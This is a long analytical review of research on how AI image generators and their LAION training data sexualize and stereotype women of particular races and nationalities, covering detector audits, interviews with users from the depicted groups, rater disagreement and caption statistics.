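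However, their measure of the face, which psychologists call facial prominence, would be useful for both. It is the proportion of the visible person that the face takes up. Measuring it by country would quantify Ghosh and Caliskan's impression that headshots were more common for American and European women, without relying on a detector's classification of images as sexual.

Some audits of newer open models also leave out race. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers trained on pictures classed as safe for work. Raters still found explicit content in 22% of the 1,200 pictures they rated. But the prompts specified gender but not race, and 86.5% of the people pictured had lighter skin, leaving about 160 pictures of people with darker skin, divided among women, men and nonbinary people.

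In that study, pictures of nonbinary people received the highest ratings for sexualization, but in Ghosh and Caliskan's audit, nonbinary people averaged only 0.10 for "sexy", well below women. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference. The difference is still a reason not to assume that the 2023 ranking of nationalities holds for newer models.

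Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, examined region and gender together in commercial generators, but they counted exotic symbols rather than signs of sexualization. They gave GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana (Gemini Flash 2.5 Image) prompts such as "women in China" for 12 countries. Four AI models then counted the cultural symbols in each image, such as ethnic clothing and religious buildings.

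The five Western countries were the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia. Zhao and Liu grouped the other seven as "Eastern", including Brazil and Russia. The average numbers of cultural symbols per picture were:

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern countries | 3.90 | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Western countries | 2.43 | 2.37 | 0.06 |

The intersectional gap is 1.32 symbols. The AI coders also rated Eastern women the least modern-looking of the four groups, at 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.79 for Eastern men and about 3.1 for both Western groups.

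The significance test for this gap is doubtful. The reported statistics imply that it used 264 pictures of women and men, but 12 countries, two genders and three models make only 72. With 72 pictures, the published averages and spreads would give a p-value of about 0.13 for the gap in cultural symbols, instead of the reported 0.003, which means a gap this large would occur by chance fairly often. The simpler difference between Eastern and Western women would be better supported, with a p-value of about 0.03.

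Even if the gap is real, a score for cultural symbols doesn't measure sexualization. A fully covered woman in traditional dress in front of a temple would score high, and a woman in a bikini on an empty beach would score zero. The finding fits the old stereotype of the exotic Eastern woman, and exotic costume can help sexualize someone in a picture. To show that it does so here, researchers would have to score the same pictures for sexualization.

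Castleman and Korolova's work on Meta's generator comes closest to testing the complaint on a commercial model, but it covers only Black and white subjects. None of these audits compares how often a current commercial model sexualizes Asian or Latin American women with how often it sexualizes white women. They therefore don't show whether companies have fixed the problem that Ghosh and Caliskan found or whether it persists in a milder form.

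### "Asian" women in two versions of Stable Diffusion

A January 2026 study by Doh and colleagues is more useful for studying depictions of Asian women because it used the same prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. It has 26,400 pictures, 200 for each combination of race, gender and description. The researchers checked the uncropped pictures with the same kind of NSFW detector that Ghosh and Caliskan used.

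The detector flagged women more often than men. Doh and colleagues also looked at the pictures themselves and saw that both versions regularly showed women with bare necks and shoulders and visible cleavage, whatever adjective the prompt contained. So the newer version hadn't removed the difference between women and men. An appendix plots the detector's results by race as well, but the conclusion they draw from the results is about gender, and they don't single out Asian women as more sexualized than Black or white women.

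When prompts used the word "Asian", both versions generated only faces that the researchers considered Northeast Asian, meaning Chinese, Korean or Japanese in appearance. Results from such prompts therefore don't apply to Indian, Indonesian or Filipina women, and they can't confirm or refute Ghosh and Caliskan's score for India.

Doh and colleagues mainly studied attractiveness. They generated faces with no adjective in the prompt and measured whether these were more like the faces from "attractive" prompts or those from "unattractive" ones. When they compared the version 2.1 faces using CLIP, Asian women were the only group whose no-adjective faces were significantly closer to the "attractive" ones. In version 3.5, this was true of all three groups of women, and the shift was largest for white women.

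These shifts were tiny. The shift for Asian women in version 2.1 was 0.009 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. The reported p-values are extremely small, but they come from comparing every picture with every other, so a few hundred pictures yield tens of thousands of pairs that aren't independent. A second program, designed for face recognition, found no significant shift for any group in version 2.1.

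Looking attractive isn't the same as looking sexual, and Doh and colleagues cropped these pictures to the face. Still, the comparison shows that an audit's conclusions can depend on which version it tests. Someone who tested only version 2.1 might conclude that Stable Diffusion beautifies Asian women in particular, while someone who tested only version 3.5 might conclude that it beautifies all women, white women most.

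### Lensa users' reports and the low score for Japan

Japan's score of 0.13 is the lowest that Ghosh and Caliskan published. That seems to contradict the complaints about Lensa, especially Heikkilä's report of 16 topless avatars out of 100. It also seems to contradict *Imagining the Far East* (2025), in which East Asian users judged pictures of East Asian women from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and found the most sexualization in Stable Diffusion's.

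*Imagining the Far East* does not really conflict with this finding, because it compares generators, not races. Stable Diffusion could sexualize East Asian and white women equally and still sexualize East Asian women more than DALL-E does. The participants may also have noticed things that a detector does not measure, such as a submissive pose.

The Lensa reports are harder to reconcile with the audit, because Heikkilä's white colleague got far fewer sexualized avatars than she did. The reports compare so few users that this racial gap could be a coincidence. If it isn't, differences between the app and the audit could explain why the gap appeared only in the app.

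One difference is the version of the model. Lensa launched Magic Avatars in late November 2022, before Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out, so it must have started with an earlier version. According to Doh and colleagues, the developers of 2.1 trained it on parts of LAION-5B from which automated filters had removed content judged unsafe. That should reduce nudity in general, but it doesn't explain the order of the countries, because Venezuelan women scored 0.77 in the same version. Filtering could explain Japan's low score only if it removed sexual pictures of Japanese women more thoroughly than those of Venezuelan women. That is possible, but these audits offer no direct evidence for it.

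Schneider and Hagendorff's results give some reason to think that other versions linked Asian women with nudity. The ten models they tested included versions 1.4 and 1.5, both available when Lensa's feature launched. When sexual prompts named no race, the people in the pictures were mostly white or Asian. Asian women seem to have been much less typical in ordinary pictures, at least in version 2.1. On Ghosh and Caliskan's measure, pictures for "a woman" scored 0.74 for similarity to pictures for the US, but only 0.47 for Japan and 0.44 for China.

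An invented example shows why that combination matters. Suppose a model generates 1,000 pictures of women, 20 of them sexual, and Asian women appear in 25% of the sexual pictures but only 5% of the others. Then there are five sexual pictures of Asian women and 49 ordinary ones, so about 9% of the pictures of Asian women are sexual. For all other women, it's 15 out of 946, or under 2%. Someone who looked only at the sexual pictures would miss this difference, because most of them show women who aren't Asian.

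Half of the models in Schneider and Hagendorff's audit came from Civitai, a site where hobbyists share retrained models. These often favor a particular look, so a few of them could account for many of the Asian faces, and the real numbers could be quite different.

The prompts also differed in wording. "A woman from Japan" may be associated with travel and news photographs, whereas "Asian" is also a category on pornography sites. But country names can have sexual associations too, as the high scores for the Venezuela and Colombia prompts show. Wording alone also can't explain the Lensa results, because the app identified each user with a made-up word, and it isn't known whether its hidden prompts mentioned race.

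Headshots may have kept Japan's score down. Its two averages are almost identical to the UK's, and the British pictures were mostly headshots, so the Japanese ones probably were too. That would have left the detector little to flag. Heikkilä's topless avatars showed more of the body. An audit with full-body prompts, like those in *Bias at the End of the Score*, could produce quite different scores for both Japanese and British women.

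Style is perhaps the most promising explanation for both the difference between Heikkilä and her white colleague and the low score for Japan in the audit of photographs. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for photos, which steers a model away from drawings. Lensa had styles called Anime and Kawaii, and many of Heikkilä's avatars looked like characters from anime or video games. Sexualized drawings of women are common in both anime and video games. If the model had learned to associate Asian faces with anime, it might have pushed an Asian user's portraits in that direction even in other styles, making them more sexual. A white user of the same styles would have been less affected.

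An earlier model combined with anime styles fits the reports better than wording or framing alone, but this is still a hypothesis based on very few users.

Researchers could test most of this without Lensa by asking versions 1.5 and 2.1 for "a woman from Japan", "an Asian woman" and "a white woman", each as a photo and as an anime drawing, and each as a headshot and a full-body picture. Generating 200 pictures for each of the 24 combinations would produce 4,800, about a third of what Doh and colleagues generated with each of their models. A large gap in the anime drawings but not in the photos would support the explanation based on style. A gap in both styles with version 1.5 but not with 2.1 would instead suggest that the version is responsible.

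## How people from the depicted groups judge the pictures

In Ghosh and Caliskan's audit, an NSFW detector scored pictures of Japanese women about the same as pictures of British women. But detectors respond mainly to nudity and underwear. People from the depicted groups can also judge expression, age and dress, and they know the stereotypes about their group. Their comments describe problems that detectors miss, although nobody has run the same study with white women for comparison.

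### East Asian users draw "an attractive East Asian woman"

The most detailed study is *Imagining the Far East*, by Xingyu Lan and colleagues. They recruited 20 people from China, nine from South Korea and seven from Japan. Twenty-five of the 36 were women, and the average age was 23. Each participant used DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3 to generate pictures of "an attractive East Asian woman". Participants wrote their own prompts, with some suggested words to start from, and made 675 pictures in total.

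In interviews, the participants described their ideal East Asian woman, then went through their pictures one by one and said whether they saw any bias, and why. Two coders sorted the answers into 18 perceived biases in four patterns:

| Pattern | Mentions | Perceived biases |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Western-style makeup (27), bony or sharp face (24), eyes (22), nose (21), lips (21), skin tone (15), big smile (14) |
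| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | Revealing clothing (15), porcelain skin (12), youth (10), dull eyes (9), harsh gaze (9), slenderness (5), long hair (4) |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | Ancient or exotic symbols (25), mixed-up cultures (22), details that don't fit local life (16) |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes (13) |

Just over half of the 284 mentions were about women looking too Western, and fewer than a quarter were about sexualization and feminization. These shares aren't rates, because it is unclear whether someone who made the same complaint about five pictures was counted once or five times.

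Participants were satisfied with 43.7% of the pictures: 52.7% of Midjourney's, 49.6% of DALL-E's and only 14.4% of Stable Diffusion's. Nobody got a satisfactory picture on the first try. Stable Diffusion also drew the most complaints about sexualization and feminization. For the three satisfaction rates to average 43.7%, it must have made only about a fifth of the pictures, so its lead in complaints per picture was even larger.

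### Youth, skin and gaze

Revealing clothing accounts for only 15 of the 64 mentions in the sexualization pattern. A Korean participant said of a deep V-neck in a DALL-E picture that "its neckline is a bit too low", and a Chinese participant thought a woman drawn by Stable Diffusion looked like a prostitute. A detector might have flagged some of these pictures, but it would probably have missed most of what the other 49 mentions were about.

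Several of those complaints concern what the models drew by default. A rater who saw only one picture of a slim young woman with long hair would have no reason to object, but participants noticed the pattern because they made many pictures and tried to change it. One asked for a middle-aged Chinese woman, and the models either drew a young one or awkwardly added a few wrinkles. Another wanted a plump woman and tried "fat", "chubby" and even "80kg", but kept getting slim ones.

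The comments about gaze are harder to act on. Participants complained nine times that the women looked dull or avoided eye contact, and nine times that they looked fierce. Lan and colleagues connect the dull look with the obedient "China Doll" stereotype and the fierce look with the "Dragon Lady" stereotype. Making every woman look more assertive would presumably lead to fewer complaints about dullness but more about fierceness.

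The participants' own ideal was also fairly soft. "Gentle" and "fair" were among their most common adjectives, and nobody said "sexy". They disliked an exaggerated version of this ideal, with artificially pale, doll-like skin and an expression that one Chinese participant connected with the Western stereotype of East Asians as "docile, and obedient". The difference between gentle and docile is a matter of degree and would be hard to capture with an automatic score.

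If sexualization means that sexual appeal dominates a picture, revealing clothing usually counts, but long hair or smooth skin alone does not. Together, they may still contribute to a sexual stereotype. The total of 64 is therefore better read as a count of complaints about stereotyped femininity, some of them sexual.

### Why the study can't show a racial gap

The word "attractive" probably caused some of what the participants disliked, because it steers a generator toward young, slim, smooth-skinned women of any race. Image models also tend to draw young people when the prompt doesn't specify age. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, raters judged 74% of the people pictured to be between 18 and 34, although only a third of the prompts used flattering words. A white user who asked for "an attractive white woman" might well have complained about youth and porcelain skin too.

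Lan and colleagues generated no pictures of white women or of men, and they asked participants directly about bias, which may have prompted some complaints. Still, their results suggest how East Asian users could object to pictures of Japanese women that get a low score from a detector. A headshot can show a very young woman with doll-like skin and a meek expression while showing hardly any bare skin.

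A better test would have East Asian women and white women rate the same set of pictures of both groups, made from prompts that differed only in race. If both groups of raters found the pictures of East Asian women more sexualized, that would be good evidence of a difference between the pictures. If only the East Asian raters did, they might be recognizing stereotypes that the white raters missed, or they might be more sensitive to pictures of their own group. Asking them to explain their ratings would help show which.

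### Women from Venezuela, Mexico and Egypt

The interviews and the detector scores agree about pictures of Latin American women. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users, eight of them women, each from a different country. Each woman looked at 50 pictures of "a person" and 50 of "a woman" from her own country, made with version 2.1. She then picked 20 from each set and ranked them by how well they matched her expectations.

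The women from Venezuela, Mexico and Egypt all asked about the black squares among their pictures. All three were angry when the interviewers explained the squares and said that only a handful of prompts produced them.

The safety filter had blanked eight of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women. The Venezuelan participant was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the ranking. She then pointed out that some women in the remaining pictures wore no clothes or were "making sexy or flirting eyes", and said that women in Venezuela obviously don't walk around like that. The Mexican participant found topless women among the pictures the filter had let through. The Egyptian participant called the sexualized pictures "pretty upsetting" and asked why only certain prompts produced them.

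Some of this anger came from information that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Someone who generates pictures of Venezuelan women at home sees black squares but doesn't learn that there are none for other countries. The objections to the visible pictures don't depend on that information. Some of them are about flirtatious expressions, which a detector may not register.

The Egyptian woman's reaction also slightly supports Ghosh and Caliskan's conclusion about Egypt, which their average scores supported only weakly. But she is one person, and she had already heard the interviewers' explanation.

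Mexico's set had only one black square, far fewer than the average Ghosh and Caliskan reported for Mexico and similar countries. Both studies used the same prompts and model version, so the number of black squares probably varies widely between countries or between batches of pictures.

The other women's quoted comments are about different stereotypes. The Chinese participant objected that people in her pictures wore masks, which she linked to Covid. The Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw mostly villagers. This fits the audit, in which the clearest sexualization was of Latin American women. The comments are weak evidence that the pictures of Chinese or Pakistani women weren't sexualized, because they come from one woman per country and Ghosh and colleagues chose which ones to print.

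### Veils and saris in South Asian focus groups

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports no complaints about sexualization from its focus groups in South Asia. The researchers recruited 15 people with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 with knowledge of India and eight with knowledge of Bangladesh. Each participant attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country group and suggested prompts between sessions. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each on two of four image models. The paper mentions sexualization only in its background section, which cites older scholarship on depictions of Asian women as exotic and sexually available.

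The study's design may explain why participants did not mention sexualization. Most of the prompts quoted in the paper are about festivals, food, buildings and city life, and few are about women. Participants saw only four pictures per prompt, which the researchers had generated in advance, partly for safety reasons. The lack of such comments is compatible with Ghosh and Caliskan's higher score for Indian women, since a model could sexualize women in portraits but not in street scenes.

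Pakistani participants complained of almost the opposite of sexualization in pictures of Muslim women. The women nearly always wore veils or headscarves, which one participant connected with the stereotype of Muslim women as "conservative". Participants didn't mind headscarves in pictures of Eid, a religious festival, but objected to seeing them everywhere. An NSFW detector or a measure of bare skin would rate these pictures as unproblematic. A developer who used only such scores could reduce sexualization by covering every woman up, which would make this stereotype worse.

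When a prompt mentioned saris, Bangladeshi participants in the focus groups noticed that the patterns and styling looked Indian. Their local knowledge would also help them tell an ordinary sari from a sexualized one.

An Indian participant described postcards of tribal women in heavy silver jewelry as "exotic and wondrous and magic". This recalls the colonial postcards that Alloula collected, but the comment was about existing media, not generated pictures. Some participants also saw exoticism in the generated pictures, mostly in the gaudy colors.

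### Ratings from young women and nonbinary people in Britain

Most of the raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* were women, but only a minority were women of color. All 60 lived in the UK, and 40 of the 53 whose ethnicity is listed were white. They scored the pictures from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work), and about 56% of the scores were a 1.

According to the paper, negatively worded prompts, such as ones describing a hooked nose or a puffy face, led to higher NSFW scores than neutral ones, by 0.44 points for men and 0.47 for women, but there was practically no difference for nonbinary people. The paper still concludes that negative prompts raised scores "regardless of gender". Negative prompts didn't score significantly higher than positive ones for any gender, so both negative and positive wording may have made pictures more sexual than neutral wording did.

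The effect may also run in the opposite direction. The researchers compared the groups with a function from statsmodels, a statistics library, that normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. They seem to have read its output the other way around. If so, neutral prompts had the higher NSFW scores. Reversing the signs would also explain some odd results elsewhere in the paper, such as the finding that flattering prompts made women look more "exaggeratedly ugly" than neutral prompts did. Publishing each group's average would show which direction is correct.

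The study doesn't show whether skin tone affected the NSFW scores. Raters matched each person's skin to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, but the analysis doesn't compare NSFW scores between skin types. Every picture has both ratings, so the comparison is possible, though it would reveal little about East Asian women, many of whom would fall into the same lighter types as white women.

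### How much raters disagree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, alpha was 0.77 for skin tone, 0.57 for the NSFW question and 0.23 for guesses about the person's social class. The raters therefore had a moderately consistent idea of what counts as sexual, but they were all young people in one country who used visual social media.

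Agreement was much lower when a more varied group answered a broader question. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people in the US and the UK judged how harmful 1,000 generated pictures were, including 300 pictures from a sexually explicit category. The raters formed 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Overall agreement was 0.24, but it would probably be higher for an ordinary set of pictures, because the researchers had favored pictures that trained raters disagreed about.

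Belonging to the same group made surprisingly little difference. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratios were:

| Women raters | Ratio |
|---|---|
| South Asian | 1.15 |
| White | 1.14 |
| Black | 1.12 |
| East Asian | 1.05 |
| Latina | 1.03 |

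A ratio of 1.15 could mean agreement of 0.25 within the group and about 0.22 with outsiders. Two South Asian women would then disagree with each other nearly as much as either would with someone from another group. None of these five ratios remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The "East Asian" group also included Middle Eastern raters, and the "South Asian" group also included Southeast Asian raters. The main results group pictures by type of harm, not by whether the rater shared the depicted person's race, so they can't show how East Asian women judge pictures of East Asian women.

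Differences between groups changed some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men would probably have passed, which would be under 5% of the 300 explicit pictures. South Asian raters flagged several explicit pictures that the other raters missed.

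Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared these volunteers with raters trained in safety policy in an earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. The two groups disagreed more about bias than about sexual content. Racialized sexualization can involve both, so while trained raters will probably flag a nude, they may pass a picture of a clothed woman whose pose and costume repeat a sexual stereotype about her race.

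Raters also judge pictures on behalf of other groups. White women often explained that a picture might offend someone else, such as Argentinians if it showed them as poor. The 2024 analysis suggests that people may overestimate harm when they judge it for others. The researchers asked "Does this offend you?" and "Would it offend others?" separately, which helps to distinguish the two judgments.

A language model can't yet be assumed to stand in for any of these raters. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small model to answer as a member of a given group, the correlation between its scores and that group's rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. Newer and larger models may do better.

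### Who should decide?

The question "Is this picture sexualized?" combines several questions that call for different judges. Almost anyone can say whether a woman is topless. Someone who knows saris can say whether hers is ordinary, and someone who knows the stereotype, often but not always a member of the group, can say whether her pose repeats it. Only members of the depicted group can say whether they find the picture degrading. An audit that asks these questions separately can assign each to suitable raters.

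Members of a group don't all know it equally well. In the South Asian study, participants from an oppressed caste in India described in detail demeaning images of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Other participants didn't identify these images. If the Indian participants had decided by majority vote, they could have concluded that there was no problem. Qadri and colleagues add that dividing people into ever narrower communities doesn't solve this, because each community has its own insiders and outsiders.

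People from the depicted groups can also have prejudices. Some of the East Asian users counted darker skin as a bias, and others complained that a woman looked Thai or Southeast Asian. They were objecting to inaccuracy, since they had asked for an East Asian woman. But many East Asian women have tanned skin, and one of them might reasonably find the objection to darker skin more insulting than the picture. People know best how a picture of their group affects them, but that doesn't make them an authority on how everyone in the group should look.

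Average ratings hide disagreement among raters. Suppose ten Korean women rate two pictures from 0 (not sexualized) to 4. All ten give the first picture a 2. Five give the second a 0, and five give it a 4. Both pictures average 2, but the second strongly offends half the women and doesn't bother the rest. Publishing the full spread of ratings would show the difference, and the raters' comments might explain it. If the five who objected were all older, or all religious, a developer would know whom the picture is likely to offend.

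A developer still has to decide what the model does by default. For an ordinary request such as "a woman from Korea", it seems reasonable to give extra weight to people who object to revealing pictures, because users who want one can ask for it, while a woman who gets one without asking has already seen it. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that the groups harmed by pictures should help to identify and reduce the harm, regardless of how sensitive they appear in a rating task.

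Avatars are a simpler case because each one shows a particular woman. If she uploaded headshots and considers the result sexualized, it would be strange to overrule her because a panel of other Asian women thought the picture was fine.

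## Tracing the pattern to training images and captions

The usual explanation for the racial pattern is that generators learned it from the web. The explanation depends on five claims:

1. Sexual pictures of women from some groups are common online.
2. The text that accompanies those pictures names the group.
3. The people who build training datasets keep both the pictures and the text.
4. During training, the model ties the group's name to nudity, revealing clothes and sexual poses.
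5. A neutral prompt containing the name, such as "an Asian woman", then brings out those features.

All five have to hold. Studies of pornography sites and their racial categories support the first, and there is good evidence that a lot of sexual material with racial labels got into the datasets. The evidence that this material causes the sexualized output is much weaker.

### From a web page to a training set

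Most of what researchers know comes from open datasets built by the nonprofit LAION. It released LAION-400M, with about 414 million captioned images, in 2021 and the larger LAION-5B in 2022. The early Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

The captions are mostly alt text, a description that web pages can attach to an image for screen readers to read aloud to blind people. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites research showing that even high-traffic sites provide alt text for only about half of their images, and that some sites write it mainly to raise their search rankings. Pornography sites presumably do this too, and their visitors' search terms include racial categories.

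Birhane and colleagues also write that most images with alt text that scraping tools can download are pornographic. They give no figure for this, and the claim seems too strong, since even among captions containing "Latina" they found explicit words in only 28%.

LAION took its images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used CLIP to choose which to keep. CLIP turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. LAION-400M left out pairs that scored below 0.3.

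This step removes captions that don't match their pictures, regardless of sexual content. A pornographic picture with a blunt, accurate caption should pass easily. CLIP was probably trained on many such pictures, since one version contains a unit that responds most strongly to sexual images and text.

CLIP can also score a stereotyped caption higher than an accurate one. Birhane and colleagues used it to score two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's rule would have kept only the second. The researchers chose this example to show that such errors can happen, so it isn't evidence of how common they are.

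### What the searches returned

In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues tried the search page that came with LAION-400M. Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman" returned images from pornographic sites. So did searches for "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"), and even "big" and "small". Some of the images showed rape, and others were edited pictures of female celebrities.

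Heikkilä's search of Stable Diffusion's training data for "Asian" a year later had much the same result, almost only pornography.

These searches show that the material was there and easy to find, but they are weak evidence about captions. LAION's page used CLIP to find the images closest to the search term, so an image could come up for "Asian" even if its caption didn't contain the word. If CLIP associated "Asian" with pornography, the results would look the same however few captions made that connection. Birhane and colleagues raise this possibility, which also applies to Heikkilä's search if her tool worked the same way.

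The top results are also a tiny, unrepresentative part of the dataset. The first page could be full of pornography even if 99% of the pictures of Asian women were ordinary.

The searches don't establish a racial gap either. Birhane and colleagues don't report a search for "white woman", and they write that even terms with the weakest link to womanhood returned pornography. If "Abuela" and "small" also return it, the problem may be how the dataset represents women in general.

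### How many "Latina" captions are explicit?

Birhane and colleagues also searched the text directly, to avoid relying on CLIP. They found every caption containing "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture), "Latina" or "nun", then checked whether the caption or the image's web address contained any of seven words, including "porn", "sex" and "hot".

LAION had also used CLIP to label each image "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW". The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves out images labeled "unlikely":

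| Word | Captions | Explicit word in caption or address | Explicit word, and image not labeled "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 7% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 18% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 7% |

The two ways of counting give very different results for "Desi". Birhane and colleagues conclude that LAION's labels are unreliable, which may be true, but their word list could also explain the difference. They don't say whether "hot" had to be a separate word. If it didn't, every caption or address containing "photo" would count as explicit.

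"Latina" is well above "nun" on both counts, while "Desi" is no higher than "nun" on the stricter one. The evidence that captions sexualize the group is therefore stronger for Latinas than for South Asians. A count for "woman" or "blonde" would make the evidence stronger still, but the paper doesn't give one.

Doh and colleagues give another figure for "Latina", writing that 20% of its captions in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. They credit an October 2022 Bloomberg article. The Washington Post's 2023 investigation of image generators is a less likely source for the figure, because it came out after Bloomberg's article and Doh and colleagues cite it separately, for the sexualization of women in generated pictures. GeekWire's *AI imaging software generates a gallery of stereotypes* mentions a different finding from that investigation, that Stable Diffusion applied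 stereotypes even to inanimate objects.

Doh and colleagues don't say how many captions the 20% refers to. The 2021 figure, 28% of 37,769 captions, is better to quote because its denominator is known. The two figures describe different collections and may use different lists of explicit words, so the difference between them isn't evidence of improvement.

Both figures are percentages of captions that contain the word "Latina", not of all pictures of Latin American women. Only about one caption in 11,000 in LAION-400M contains the word, and most pictures of Latin American women are probably captioned without it.

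### Marking

Linguists call a term "marked" when it signals a departure from an assumed default, as "woman doctor" does. Caption writers often mark race in the same way, describing a white woman as "a woman" and an Asian woman as "an Asian woman".

CLIP seems to have learned to specify race more often for people who aren't white. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan had CLIP label photos of faces either "a photo of a person" or with a race. It labeled 47.9% of the white faces "person", but 5% or less of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino ones.

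Marking could tie "Asian" to pornography even if Asian and white women appeared in it equally often. Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 ordinary and 1,000 pornographic pictures of each group, and that the captions name race as follows (all figures invented):

| | Asian women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions that name race | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pornographic captions that name race | 600 | 20 |
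| Pornographic share of captions that name race | 37.5% | 16.7% |

Most pornography showing white women has captions that just say "woman", a label it shares with a much larger number of ordinary pictures. Only 6.8% of captions that name no race are pornographic. Adding "Asian" to a prompt would then move the model toward much more sexual material.

The gap depends on how much more often pornographic captions name race than ordinary captions do within each group. In the table, they name it six times as often for Asian women but only twice as often for white women. If 60 of the pornographic captions for white women named their race instead of 20, the share would be 37.5% for both groups, even though ordinary captions would still name race ten times as often for Asian women.

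"White" also describes many other things in captions, such as dresses, walls and cars, which probably weakens any link a model learns between the word and a particular kind of woman.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used AI models to find the people in that dataset and label their apparent gender and race. They labeled about 200 million people, though race was unclear for more than half. Researchers could now measure marking directly by comparing these labels with the original captions to see how often captions name the race of each group, in sexual and in ordinary pictures.

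The race labels are imperfect. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier, and disagreement was common over who looked East Asian and who looked Southeast Asian. Labeling errors matter less for a count over millions of pictures than for any single picture, unless they are more common in sexual pictures.

### Repeated images and larger datasets

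Heikkilä also writes that the more often a dataset repeats something, such as Asian women in sexually graphic scenes, the stronger the association becomes in the model. This happens because training adjusts the model each time a copy appears, so ten copies of a picture have roughly as much influence as ten different pictures.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different pictures captioned "Asian woman", of which 100 are pornographic. If each pornographic picture appears ten times and each ordinary one once, the model trains on 1,900 pictures, and 53% of them are pornographic instead of 10%.

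*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, consists of duplicates, or about 700 million image-caption pairs. But repetition only strengthens the link if sexual pictures of a group have more copies than ordinary ones. Advertisements and stock photos are often copied too, and these audits don't count duplicates by race.

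*Into the LAION's Den* mainly examines whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. A program trained to detect misogyny and racism flagged 0.30% of a sample of captions from LAION-400M and 0.34% of a sample from LAION-2B-en. The paper's headline increase of 12% is the smallest that fits the two margins of error, and the central estimates are about 15% apart. One possible reason for the increase is that LAION lowered its CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28.

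The same paper shows that sexual images are more likely to have hateful captions. About 6% of the captions for images that LAION's NSFW classifier flagged were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. The paper doesn't separate misogyny from racism, so these figures reveal little about which women the captions demean.

Some captions about sexual violence against women accompanied harmless pictures. A model trained on these pairs would connect sexual words with ordinary-looking women. That could affect who appears when a user asks for a sexual picture, but it wouldn't explain why neutral prompts produce sexual pictures.

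In another audit by Birhane and colleagues, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a model trained on LAION-400M classified 21% of Black women's faces as "criminal", and one trained on LAION-2B-en classified 41% that way. This result concerns crime, not sexualization, but it suggests that a model's associations can change much more than the share of bad captions does. Even an exact count of pornographic "Asian" captions might therefore be a poor guide to how sexual the generated pictures are.

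Generators could also worsen the bias in training data. Caliskan told MIT Technology Review that biased generated pictures will flood the internet and become training data for later models. If people post sexualized pictures of Asian women and label them "Asian", the next dataset will contain more such pictures.

### Do captions predict what a model draws?

The best evidence that captions shape a model's output comes from Girrbach and colleagues, though it concerns gender. They searched the LAION-400M captions for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated what share of the matching pictures showed women, excluding pictures with both women and men. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the same share.

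The two shares were closely related, with a correlation of 0.80. A straight line fitted to the share in the captions accounted for about 64% of the variation in the generated pictures. For one version of CLIP, the figure was 57%, 64% or 71%, depending on which of three photo sets the test used.

The paper summarizes this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. This means that the captions predict much of the difference between words, such as "sailor" producing fewer women than "nurse", not that the data caused 60–70% of the bias. The fit would be just as good if a model drew 20 percentage points fewer women for every word than the captions would suggest.

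The correlation also doesn't rule out other sources. The text encoder in these versions of Stable Diffusion is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a dataset it hasn't released. Some of the generator's associations with "sailor" could come from that dataset. The correlation would still be high if both datasets reflected the same patterns on the web.

Girrbach and colleagues tried to do the same for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. About four times as many people were labeled white as Black, the next largest group. There is therefore no equivalent figure for how well captions predict racial bias, and none for sexualization.

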